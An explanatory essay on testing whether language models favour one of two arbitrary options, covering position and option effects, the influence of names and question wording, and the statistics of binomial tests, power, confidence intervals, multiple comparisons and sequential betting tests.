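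To imitate temperature 1, Yin and colleagues add a random number between −0.4 and 0.4 to the value of the first option. When *a* is first, it now loses only if the random number is below −0.1, so it wins 62.5% of the time. When *b* is first, it loses only if the number is below −0.3, so it wins 87.5% of the time. Over both orders, *b* wins 62.5% of the time, a preference that doesn't show at temperature 0.

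In the additive model, a preference is robust if the option effect is larger than the position effect, and fragile if it is smaller but not zero. This suggests a way to classify preferences at temperature 1 alone. The option effect is larger if the same option wins a majority in both orders, and the position effect is larger if the majority changes with the order. This is useful for commercial models that no longer accept temperature 0, although with a reasoning model you can't infer from the result what temperature 0 would have produced.

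Yin and colleagues tried their method on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. They asked each model which of two paint colours was best for a child's room, using one pair at each of four quality levels, for a total of twelve sets. At temperature 0, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time in every set, so their choices looked purely positional. At temperature 1, with 600 trials per set, eight of the twelve sets showed a statistically significant preference. Most of these preferences were small, but Llama 3 8B picked hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time.

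The twelve out of twelve is weak evidence of how common such cases are, because the researchers had chosen pairs in which neither colour won consistently. The count of eight is also a little uncertain. The published p-values match one-sided tests, although nobody had predicted which colour would win. Doubling them for a two-sided test reduces the count to seven. But the plain binomial test overstates the noise when order is balanced, and correcting for this would raise the count again.

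All three models date from 2024 and are several generations old. Yin and colleagues repeated only the position part of the test on a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which is also no longer current. At temperature 1, it picked the first colour 91% of the time in the best set and 2% in the worst.

That reversal appeared in the older models too. GPT-4o-mini picked the first colour 98% of the time at the highest quality level but only 21% at the lowest. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 3 8B strongly favoured the first option. With unattractive colours, the same model favoured the second. A model's position effect therefore has to be measured with the same options and prompt as the option effect, rather than measured once and subtracted from later results.

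A fragile preference between Dovil and Tamek is a small option effect outweighed by a larger position effect. "Fragile" shouldn't suggest that the model is making a mistake here, because neither arbitrary option is worse. Yin and colleagues worry about a different case, in which order can make a model pick the worse of two job candidates.

### What swap consistency can show

A quicker test is to ask each question once in each order and count how often the model picks the same option both times. This share is called swap consistency, and the flip rate is the share of questions where the pick changes. Researchers use swap consistency mostly for models that judge other models' answers.

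Swapping the order of the options can reveal position bias that repeating the same prompt misses, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language model judges at temperature 0 and collected about 541,000 judgments. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for giving the same verdict when a question was repeated, yet it had the largest position bias, with a first-position share 19.2 percentage points away from 50%.

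Flip rates depend on the material. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for flips, the median rate was 9% on one set of questions and 17% on a harder one. Zarei, Chang and colleagues found much higher rates in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), where four judges had to choose between two summaries of similar length. The lowest rate was 24%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 53% in one layout.

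With real answers, a flip means at least one of the two verdicts was wrong, but arbitrary options have no wrong verdict, and a fair coin would flip half the time. You can't tell a coin from a model with strong biases from the flip rate alone. The calculated examples below show this, assuming one trial in each order and independent answers.

| Chance of Dovil when first | Chance of Dovil when second | Same name both times | First position both times | Second position both times |
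|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 16% | 16% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

A model that picks Dovil 80% of the time when it is first and 50% when it is second has the same swap consistency as a fair coin, even though it has both a position effect and an option effect. The direction of its flips distinguishes it from the coin. The model picks the first position in both orders four times as often as it picks the second position in both orders, while a fair coin produces equal numbers of each on average.

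Zarei and colleagues counted the two kinds of flip separately and found that the favoured position could depend on the prompt layout, which the total would have hidden. When the summaries came before the article, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary was second in both orders 3.6 times as often as whichever was first. When the article came before the summaries, it picked whichever was first in both orders 52 times as often as whichever was second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favoured summary was the one next to the article. A model's preference for the first option may therefore hold for only one prompt layout. The first summary was always labelled A and the second B, so part of the effect could come from the labels, but a fixed preference for one label wouldn't explain the reversal.

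A judge can have a net position bias near zero and still be sensitive to order. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a judge could get the same figure by favouring the first answer on half the questions and the second on the rest. The flip rate would show this.

High swap consistency is stronger evidence. If a model picks Dovil in nearly every trial in both orders, position isn't determining the answer. But the result applies only to the wording tested, and if Dovil was labeled "A" in every trial, the label could still be the cause.

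### Whether averaging over both orders is enough

If a balanced test cancels the position effect, a researcher could reasonably report only the average. Suppose a developer uses a model to break thousands of ties between suppliers and wants each supplier to win equally often. Randomizing the order removes the advantage of being listed first, but it doesn't remove a preference for one supplier's name.

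The average has two drawbacks as a measure of the option effect. One is that a strong position effect pulls the average toward 50%. Suppose the option effect is 0.4, which would give Dovil 60% of the answers if position didn't matter. With a position effect of 3, Dovil gets 97% when it is first and 7% when it is second, for an average of 52%. The option effect is still 0.4, but the average makes it look negligible. At temperature 0 the average would be exactly 50%, which is why Yin and colleagues don't regard averaging as a full remedy.

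Averaging the log-odds instead of the shares recovers the 0.4. This takes many trials when the shares are close to 0% or 100%, and it fails if the model never picks one of the options in one of the orders, because the log-odds are then infinite. If the model's probabilities are available, using them directly avoids both problems.

An average also can't show whether the model was undecided or changed its answer with the order. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) put each question to a judge four times, using two wordings in both orders, and took the majority vote. For Qwen3.6-27B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of two-to-two ties from 19% to 39%. Across five datasets at temperature 0, the judge had picked whichever answer came first in all four calls in 905 of 929 ties, so these ties don't show that it found the answers equally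 good.

Two judges with the same average can therefore produce different decisions. In a calculation by Feng and colleagues, both judges pick the better answer 60% of the time overall. The first judge has the same 60% rate in either order, and the better answer wins a majority of its four votes 48% of the time. The second judge picks the better answer every time when it is first and 20% of the time when it is second. With this judge, the better answer wins a majority 36% of the time, and most of the other results are ties.

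The remedy requires no more testing, because a balanced test already contains the data. Instead of reporting that Dovil won 52% of the time, the researcher can report that it won 97% when it was first and 7% when it was second. This matters to a developer who always lists suppliers alphabetically, because the supplier at the top of the list would win almost every tie.

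## What invented names and question wording bring with them

Suppose a test with balanced order and labels still shows a lean towards Dovil over Tamek. The names must be the cause, but it could be any of several differences between them. Dovil comes earlier in the alphabet and is one letter away from "devil". Tamek begins and ends with a hard consonant. The model may also split the two names into different numbers of tokens. Any of these differences could affect the choice, even though invented names have no dictionary meaning.

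Sound alone affects how people judge unfamiliar words. In 1929, the linguist Edward Sapir gave people two unfamiliar object names, "mil" and "mal", and they judged the mal to be larger (*Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, 2025). In *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, Zhao (2026) extended this to the whole alphabet with 4,420 pairs of nonwords that differ in one letter, such as "brev" and "brov". Three language models rated each nonword on nine scales, including size, brightness and pleasantness. Of the 220 letter contrasts, 218 made a significant difference on at least one scale. The letter *i* made a word seem small, bright and fast, and *o* made it seem large, dark and heavy.

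When choosing between nonwords, native English speakers agreed with the models' ratings 85.3% of the time for pairs with strong effects, and 65.7% of the time when Zhao drew pairs at random to cover all the contrasts. Their choices depended mostly on the letter, not the rest of the word. But the questions were ones such as "Which sounds bigger?", and a neutral prompt such as "Choose one" doesn't mention size. The ratings show that models can tell nonwords apart by their letters, but not that they choose by letter when the question is neutral.

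Other evidence suggests that models make little use of such cues. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) asked five models which of two invented Italian words was closer in meaning to a real word. The models agreed with individual human participants between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, and agreement was significantly above chance for only one of the ten combinations of model and prompt. A much simpler program that represents words by their overlapping groups of letters reached 66.3%.

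One possible reason is tokenization. GPT-4o splits the invented word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real Italian diminutive ending, but it splits "silargloipe" into four fragments with no useful meaning. Low agreement with people doesn't prove that a model's own choices are even, because the model could have strong leanings that people don't share.

A name's resemblance to something familiar can affect a model's choice far more than its sound. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) showed three models one well-known skincare brand and nine invented ones with identical specifications. The models recommended the known brand in all 670 trials. When an invented brand had even a small advantage in rating, price, reviews or ingredients, they recommended it 64% to 80% of the time. Familiarity therefore worked as a tiebreaker, which matters here because two arbitrary options are always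 tied.

### Numbers, baby names and fictional cities

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues measured 29 features of this kind in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026). The title refers to the finding that people match the made-up word "bouba" with round shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones. The options were 200 random numbers below 1,000, the 100 most common female and 100 most common male first names in the US census, and 199 city names that Gemini 2.5 Flash invented.

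For each kind of option, the researchers arranged the options in a circle in random order and paired each one with its two neighbours, which gave about 200 pairs. They showed every pair in both orders with each of 50 paraphrases of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?", for a total of about 20,000 comparisons per model for each kind of option. They set the temperature to 1 and told the model to reply with only the chosen option.

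For each feature, they took the pairs whose options differed on it and calculated how often the option with more of the feature won. The table gives some of these win rates. Soft letters are those that resemble "bouba" more than "kiki".

| Option | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 70% | 78% | 79% | 76% | 72% |
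| Name starting with a vowel | 76% | 74% | 60% | 74% | 75% |
| City starting with a vowel | 64% | 64% | 53% | 64% | not tested |
| Name with more soft letters | 60% | 59% | 53% | 62% | 60% |
| City with more soft letters | 57% | 60% | 57% | 61% | not tested |
| Number shown first | 59% | 50% | 63% | 48% | 57% |
| Name shown first | 52% | 51% | 82% | 51% | 57% |
| City shown first | 51% | 47% | 51% | 39% | not tested |

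All five models strongly preferred larger numbers. Position effects again varied with the options. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name 82% of the time but the first city only 51% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini chose the second city more often than the first.

Length made no clear difference when models chose between baby names, but they chose the longer of two city names only 39% to 43% of the time. Models also favoured names that were more common among babies born in 2020 over names more common among those born in 1960, choosing the 2020 names 65% to 75% of the time. A researcher who uses ordinary first names as neutral options may therefore be measuring a preference for recently popular names.

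### What a meaningless ranking can produce

A model can choose names with soft letters 60% of the time without responding to the letters themselves. Suppose it has a fixed ranking of 200 names that has nothing to do with sound. By chance, the softer names will sit a little higher or lower in that ranking than the others. Because the model follows the same ranking every time, it gives the same answer in all 100 comparisons of a pair. The 20,000 comparisons then contain about as much information on soft letters as 200 coin tosses.

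With 200 coin tosses, the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points, so a meaningless ranking can easily give any feature a win rate between 43% and 57%. If only 64 of the pairs differ on a feature, as with city names that start with a vowel, the range widens to about 38% to 62%. The true ranges are slightly wider because each option appears in two pairs.

Blumer and colleagues checked for this by putting the options in a random order, letting that order decide every comparison, and calculating the win rates as if a model had made the choices. They published three of these rankings as examples. In one, the larger number won 41% of the time. In another, the name with more soft letters won 58% of the time, and in the third, the city that started with a vowel won 61% of the time. For the full check, they repeated the shuffle 25,000 times to get a range of chance results for each feature.

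A random ranking is unlikely to give larger numbers 70% to 79% of the wins, or to give names that start with a vowel the 74% to 76% that four of the models gave them. But the 64% for cities whose names start with a vowel is close to what a random ranking produced, and it isn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

The evidence that models lean toward soft letters, the finding in the study's title, is also modest. The lean appears among both baby names and cities, which strengthens the evidence because these are separate sets of options. Agreement among several models adds less, because models trained on similar text may share a ranking that has some other cause.

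Suppose a test uses only one pair of names, and the model always picks Dovil over Tamek. Dovil comes earlier in the alphabet, contains a *v*, and resembles "devil". The result can't show which of these features matters, or whether any of them does.

### Changing one feature at a time

Features also tend to occur together, so even a win rate well outside the random range can be attributed to the wrong feature. Larger numbers usually have larger digit sums, for example, so a model that seems to favour one may be responding to the other. Minimal pairs, which differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible, help to separate them. The numbers 298 and 302 have very different digit sums, 19 and 5, but they are nearly the same size, both are even, and neither repeats a digit.

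Blumer and colleagues generated minimal pairs for each feature and spread them across the range of the other features, so that no result would depend on one kind of number or name. Popularity among babies born in 2020 still had an effect, raising a name's win rate from 50% to between 75% and 86%.

The result for multiples of 10 was more surprising. They won only 37% to 52% of the time in the original pairs, and the researchers describe two of the models as avoiding them. But in the minimal pairs, being a multiple of 10 raised the win rate by 31 to 35 percentage points. This is probably because multiples of 10 have other disadvantages. They are never prime, while primes won 60% to 73% of their comparisons, and their final zero lowers the digit sum. When the opponent shares these disadvantages, the models' preference for round numbers becomes visible. A raw win rate can therefore make a feature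 seem to hurt a number's chances when it actually helps them.

Minimal pairs are harder to make with invented names, because changing one letter often changes something else. "Brev" resembles "brevity" but "brov" doesn't, and the two may also split into different tokens. Zhao tested each letter contrast in about 20 pairs of nonwords, so that incidental differences in any one pair mattered less.

### Questions that seem to mean the same

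A language model wrote the 50 questions in the study by Blumer and colleagues, with instructions to keep the meaning of the original. Most look interchangeable, such as "Which of the two names do you find more appealing?" and "Which name, from the pair, gets your vote?" But one was "Regarding these two names, which one would you put first?", and Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly answered it with the name that came first in the alphabet. When asked the same question about numbers, it picked the smaller one, which comes first on the number line, although it usually favoured the larger.

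The answer is sensible, but the question should not have been treated as a paraphrase. A careful reader could have removed it before the test, but reading doesn't catch every problem. "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" also gave unusual results in some comparisons, and nothing in its wording explains why.

The other questions also differed, but less. Wording typically accounted for between 1% and 20% of the variation in the results. Commands such as "Please indicate" seemed to shift choices further towards the first option, while questions interrupted by an extra phrase shifted them towards the second. These patterns are tentative, because a model sorted the questions into groups and the groups are small. A question with a strong position effect for names often had one for cities as well, so a researcher can try out questions on spare pairs and replace those with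 the strongest effects before the real test.

Wording can change the size of a position effect without changing its direction. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's Gemma 4 two short notes that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and measured which word the model favoured. The word in the first note had an advantage in all ten versions of the prompt, but the advantage ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 in log-odds. If nothing else favoured either word, the model would choose the first one 54% of the time at the low end of that range and 71% at the high end.

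The verb in a question can also change the answer. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models for brands in 42 categories. The models usually said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. The table shows how often a model gave its most common answer to the "name" question.

| Request | Same brand as when naming |
|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% |
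| Choose a brand | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick one | 31% |

These were open questions, not forced choices, and their verbs differ in meaning. A request to name something can be met with whatever comes to mind, while a request to recommend something calls for a judgment. With Dovil and Tamek there is nothing to judge, so "name", "choose" and "recommend" may look equivalent to the researcher. The model may still treat them differently, so it is safer to use one verb throughout or report results for each verb separately.

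### Arbitrary group names

Some experiments use arbitrary names for groups or teams. Letters may not be neutral names, because A comes before B and is a better grade. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used "Group Blue" and "Group Green" because they were concerned that letters would suggest a hierarchy or a grade to a language model. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) gives some support to this concern. In its experiment, models received patient data that had no predictive value, labelled either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Three of the four models relied on the data more when the labels had an order.

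Colours have associations too, so choosing colours isn't enough. As a stronger safeguard, Soffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two colours swapped, and the results stayed within 1%. The colours therefore made little difference. Group membership had a larger effect. The models adopted a wrong answer from seven other participants 13.3% of the time when there were no groups, 16.4% when the participants belonged to the model's own group, and 4.2% when they belonged to the other group.

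Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, reshuffled team names such as Blue and Gold, or Circle and Square, for every run. Each model divided ten points between a member of its own team and a member of another. When the model couldn't keep any points for itself, it gave the own-team member up to 9.6 points more, depending on the model. For many models, changing the wording also changed this gap, typically by 3 to 5 points, and saying "team" instead of "group" raised it to the full 10 for two models.

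Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed no gap because they split the points evenly. They might still favor one name in a forced choice, which doesn't allow a five-five split.

### How to make better options

The easiest way to get invented names is to ask a language model for a list, but such lists have patterns. The supposedly fictional cities that Blumer and colleagues got from Gemini included Rome, Athens and Troy, as well as 18 consecutive places from the video game *The Sims 4*. On almost every question, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the ancient cities and the places from the game, and disfavoured cities named after medieval trades, such as Potter's Wheel. Programs that assemble names from common letter patterns, such as Wuggy, which generated the Italian pseudowords, avoid these themes.

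It's best to generate many more candidate names than the test needs, because many will fail the checks. Chu and Hou started with 30 names per product category and kept nine, after dropping any that had more than 100 Google results or led one of their three models to produce specific product knowledge. For short names, it also helps to look for real words one letter away, which would have ruled out Dovil.

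The next step is to match the two names in each pair on the features that are known to matter:

- length, number of syllables and number of tokens
- whether the first letter is a vowel
- the share of vowels and of soft letters
- resemblance to real words or names

Two invented names can't be matched perfectly, since one always comes earlier in the alphabet. Such differences can be balanced across pairs instead. For example, the softer-sounding name can come earlier in the alphabet in half of the pairs and later in the rest.

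Fitch went further and excluded word pairs when the model favoured one word by more than about 7 to 1. This made sense because the study was about position and framing, and word preferences were a nuisance. If the study were about word preferences, the filter would remove the strongest ones and make the model look less biased than it is.

If the names stand for something else, the researcher should assign them at random and give each name every role equally often. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model favours local suppliers over foreign ones, and calls one supplier Dovil and the other Tamek. The model's preference for local suppliers is 0.3 in log-odds, and the name Dovil adds 0.5 to whichever supplier has it. The local supplier wins 69% of the time when it is called Dovil (0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8) and 45% when it is called Tamek (0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2). Either figure alone would misstate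 the preference, but the average of the two log-odds is 0.3, the effect of being local.

*Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) used this method with the letters A, B and C, changing which letter stood for which role from one query to the next and covering all six possible assignments. Giving the six assignments exactly equal weight changed the main results by at most 0.1 percentage points, so any preference for a letter had already cancelled out.

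Random assignment can't remove the effect of the names when the test is about the names themselves. To test a claim about names in general, or about a feature such as soft letters, a researcher needs many pairs of names, and more trials on the same pair are no substitute. With 20 pairs, a meaningless ranking can easily favour the softer name in 6 to 14 of them, however often the researcher repeats each question.

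Testing one pair of names supports a claim only about that pair. If a model favors Dovil over Tamek in both orders, under both labels and in several wordings, a developer who plans to use these names with that model has good reason to expect it to favor Dovil again. The result gives no reason to expect the model to favor Dovil over a third name, and it doesn't show why the model favored Dovil. To test whether the resemblance to "devil" is responsible, the researcher would need other pairs in which one name resembles a familiar word and the other doesn't.

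## Fixing the number of trials and the threshold in advance

Suppose a researcher has matched the two names, balanced order and labels, and counted 60 answers for Dovil in 100 trials. It is easy to find reasons to call this an option effect or to attribute it to chance. The researcher can avoid arguing over the result by choosing the test, the number of trials and the threshold (the result beyond which to reject the null hypothesis) before the first trial.

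### The exact binomial test

The exact binomial test adds up the chances, under the null hypothesis of even odds, of every result at least as uneven as the observed one. The sum is the p-value. If one name gets $k$ of $n$ answers, and $k$ is more than half, then

$$p = 2\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

The sum covers majorities of $k$ or more for that name, and the factor of 2 adds the equally large majorities for the other name. A fair chooser gives Dovil 60 or more answers out of 100 in 2.84% of batches. Doubling that gives a p-value of 0.057 for a count of 60, and the p-value for a count of 61 is 0.035.

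A p-value of 0.035 means that a fair chooser would produce a result at least this uneven in 3.5% of batches. People often misread it as the chance that the model is fair, which also depends on how common fair choosers are. The experiments with coin flips and word pairs suggest they are rare.

This is the two-sided test, which counts majorities for either name. The one-sided test leaves out the factor of 2 and counts only majorities for one name, which the researcher must pick beforehand. It requires a smaller majority but can't detect a skew toward the other name, even if the researcher predicted Dovil and the model picks Tamek 90 times out of 100. Researchers rarely have a good reason to predict which of two invented names a model will favor, so they usually use the two-sided test. An exception is when they run a second batch to confirm a lean found in the first.

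| Trials | Smallest majority that reaches the two-sided 5% level | Its p-value | p-value with one answer fewer | Smallest majority for a one-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 | 0.115 | 15 |
| 50 | 33 | 0.033 | 0.065 | 32 |
| 100 | 61 | 0.035 | 0.057 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 532 | 0.046 | 0.054 | 527 |

Because counts are whole numbers, no majority gives a p-value of exactly 0.05. A test with 100 trials and a threshold of 61 has a false-positive rate of 3.5%, below the intended 5%. With five trials or fewer, even a unanimous result isn't significant at the two-sided 5% level.

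### Why the threshold has to come first

Results of 60 and 61 differ by one answer and are almost equally strong evidence. A researcher who gets 60 may reasonably feel that a p-value of 0.057 is close enough to the threshold.

The false-positive rate depends on the whole rule, including what the researcher would have done with other results. If the rule is to report a skew at 61 or more, a fair chooser triggers it in 3.5% of batches. If the researcher accepts 60 after seeing it, the rate is at least 5.7%. A researcher who relaxed the threshold for 60 would probably have relaxed it for 59 or 58 too. If they would have accepted any majority of 58 or more, the rate is 13%, regardless of the p-value they report.

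The 5% level is arbitrary. A researcher can set the threshold at 60 or 66, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the data. A false alarm about tie-breaking between suppliers does little harm, but an auditor testing whether to accuse a company of political bias might use a level of 1% or lower.

### How many trials a skew needs

A test can also miss a real skew. Its power is the probability that it detects a real skew of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a skew of that size.

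If the model's true share for one name is $p$, the number of trials for 80% power at the two-sided 5% level is approximately

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The denominator is the size of the skew, so detecting a skew half as large takes about four times as many trials.

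| True share | Trials for 80% power | Power with 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 47 | 98% |
| 60% | 194 | 46% |
| 55% | 783 | 14% |
| 52% | about 4,900 | 5% |

The exact test needs a few more trials, about 199 instead of 194 for a true share of 60%. All of these figures assume independent trials, and repeated answers to a few prompts may carry much less information than the same number of independent trials.

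The last column shows that 100 trials can be too few. If a model's true rate of picking Dovil is 60%, a 100-trial test will miss the bias more often than it detects it. If the true rate is 52%, the test will detect the bias about as often as it would raise a false alarm on an unbiased model. Significant results from a low-power test also overstate the bias. If the true rate is 55%, a result in Dovil's favour is significant only when the model picks Dovil at least 61 times, so a 5-point lean will be measured as 11 points or more.

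To choose a row, the researcher must decide the smallest skew that would matter in practice. A developer who uses the model for occasional tie-breaks may not care if it picks one option 52% of the time, and then the 4,900 trials needed to detect that skew would be wasted.

### Intervals for small samples

Besides the p-value, a report should give a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true share in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook formula relies on the normal curve:

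$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share. It breaks down when the sample is small and the share is near 0% or 100%. If a model picks Dovil in 20 of 20 trials, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 20 trials had removed all doubt. With 18 of 20, the interval extends from 77% to 103%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested intervals in simulations with true shares spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At 100 trials, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true share only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior. If a model picks the same option in 20 of 20 trials, both intervals have a lower limit of 84%. If it picks that option in 18 of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%. The exact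 Clopper-Pearson interval is also safe, but they found it wider than necessary.

Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed answers thousands of times, do not solve the problem, because resampling 20 identical answers always gives 20 identical answers. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items.

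The choice of interval matters less near 50%, but it can still decide a borderline case. For 58 of 100, the normal formula gives 48.3% to 67.7% and Wilson gives 48.2% to 67.2%. For 60 of 100, the Wilson interval is 50.2% to 69.1%, which excludes 50%, although the exact test gives a p-value of 0.057. The Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 49.7%, so it includes 50%, consistent with the exact test. A researcher who plans to report a Wilson interval should therefore also state beforehand that the exact test makes the decision.

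### Testing many pairs

One way to manufacture a finding is to test many pairs and report the one that came out uneven. If a model is perfectly fair on 20 pairs and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one hit is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

With 100 trials per pair and a threshold of 61, each test's actual false-positive rate is 3.5%, but the chance of a false positive in at least one pair is still 51%. Larger studies have more chances to produce false positives. Alonso's 42 models and 30 word pairs allow 1,260 separate tests, and fair coins would pass up to 63 of them on average at the 5% level.

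The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 pairs, each p-value must be at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025. With 100 trials per pair, this raises the threshold from 61 to 66. It also reduces power, so detecting a true share of 60% with 80% power takes about 370 trials per pair instead of 194.

Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction and never yields fewer significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. Once a p-value is above its threshold, that result and all later ones count as not significant.

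Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false hit, while the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among all hits. With $m$ tests, it compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with $0.05 \times i/m$, finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, and counts it and all smaller ones as hits. Its standard guarantee assumes independent tests.

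Here are the three methods applied to five pairs with 100 trials each.

| Answers for the favoured name | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.0035 | below 0.010, passes | below 0.010, passes | below 0.010, passes |
| 63 | 0.0120 | fails | below 0.0125, passes | below 0.020, passes |
| 62 | 0.0210 | fails | above 0.0167, fails | below 0.030, passes |
| 61 | 0.0352 | fails | fails | below 0.040, passes |
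| 55 | 0.3682 | fails | fails | fails |

Without any correction, four pairs would count as skewed. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps all four, Holm keeps two and Bonferroni one. Benjamini-Hochberg is a sensible choice for picking pairs to test again, since a few false hits do little harm there. Holm is safer if the main finding will be a single skewed pair.

The corrections can make a large difference. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to give in to the user), applied Holm's method to all 41 of its comparisons, and 17 remained significant. The next one had a p-value of 0.0059, which would look convincing alone, but the method required 0.0021 or less at that rank. It still wasn't significant when the correction covered only the 13 comparisons from the same experiment.

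A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researcher made, including unreported ones. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) rechecked a published ranking of nine language models on a test of about 14,000 questions. Nine models form 36 pairs, and after Holm's correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant.

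Arawjo points out that a correction for multiple tests can be stricter than necessary when the tests share data. If ten wordings of one question all produce nearly the same answers, treating them as ten separate chances for a false positive overcorrects. It's better to combine them into one planned test of the pair of options.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Another way to manufacture a finding is to check the tally as it grows and stop once it becomes significant. If 60 of the first 100 trials go to Dovil, a researcher may be tempted to run 20 more. The researcher stops and reports the result if those lean towards Dovil, and otherwise can keep adding batches of 20.

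In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments that compared two groups with no real difference. Testing at 20 observations per group and again after adding 10 more to each raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 7.7%. Testing after every added observation, from 10 per group up to 50, raised it to 22%.

If a researcher tests a fair coin for bias at the 5% level after every toss, with no limit on the number of tosses, the test is certain to find a significant result eventually, because the tally drifts by chance. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this back to the 1940s. In 1954 a statistician called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The warnings had little effect, and in an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether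 to collect more data after checking for significance. One researcher, who later disowned a famous result, recalled that checking along the way had "seemed like saving money".

The temptation is stronger with language models, because another 20 trials take seconds and there are no participants to recruit. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials and not test before reaching it. Simmons and colleagues accept even an arbitrary number, as long as the researchers set it before collecting data and report it. Researchers who need to test more than once can plan the tests in advance and divide the 5% threshold among them, for instance by testing at 2.5% after 100 trials and again at 2.5% after 200.

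### A betting test that allows stopping at any time

Sequential tests let the researcher check the results after every answer and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The easiest one to understand is a bet against the null hypothesis.

A hypothetical gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on Dovil before every trial. Each Dovil answer multiplies the gambler's money by 1.2, and each Tamek answer multiplies it by 0.8. If both names have probability ½, the average multiplier is (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1, so the game is fair and no betting strategy makes money on average. If the gambler's money still grows to many times the original stake, the two names probably weren't equally likely.

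The test rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the gambler has 20 times the original stake. Against a fair coin, this happens with probability at most 5%, however long the game lasts. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20, and let $q$ be the probability of getting there. The gambler's average final wealth is then at least $20q$, because wealth can't go below zero. A fair game can't raise the average above the starting stake, so $20q \le 1$ and $q \le 5\%$. In general, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

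After 58 Dovil and 42 Tamek answers, the gambler has

$$1.2^{58} \times 0.8^{42} \approx 3.3$$

which is far from 20. With 61 Dovil answers the figure is 11, and with 63 it is 25. A model that always picks Dovil gets the gambler past 20 after 17 trials, and the researcher can stop there. As Williams (2026), in *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game*, explains in applying the same test to recordings of neurons, the researcher may peek, stop early or keep collecting data without raising the false-positive rate.

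This gambler bets only on Dovil, so the test is one-sided. A two-sided version adds a second gambler who bets on Tamek. If either could trigger a rejection at 20, the false-positive rate could reach 10%, so each needs a threshold of 40. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) gives this doubling as the way to keep the total error at the chosen level when the two sides are tied.

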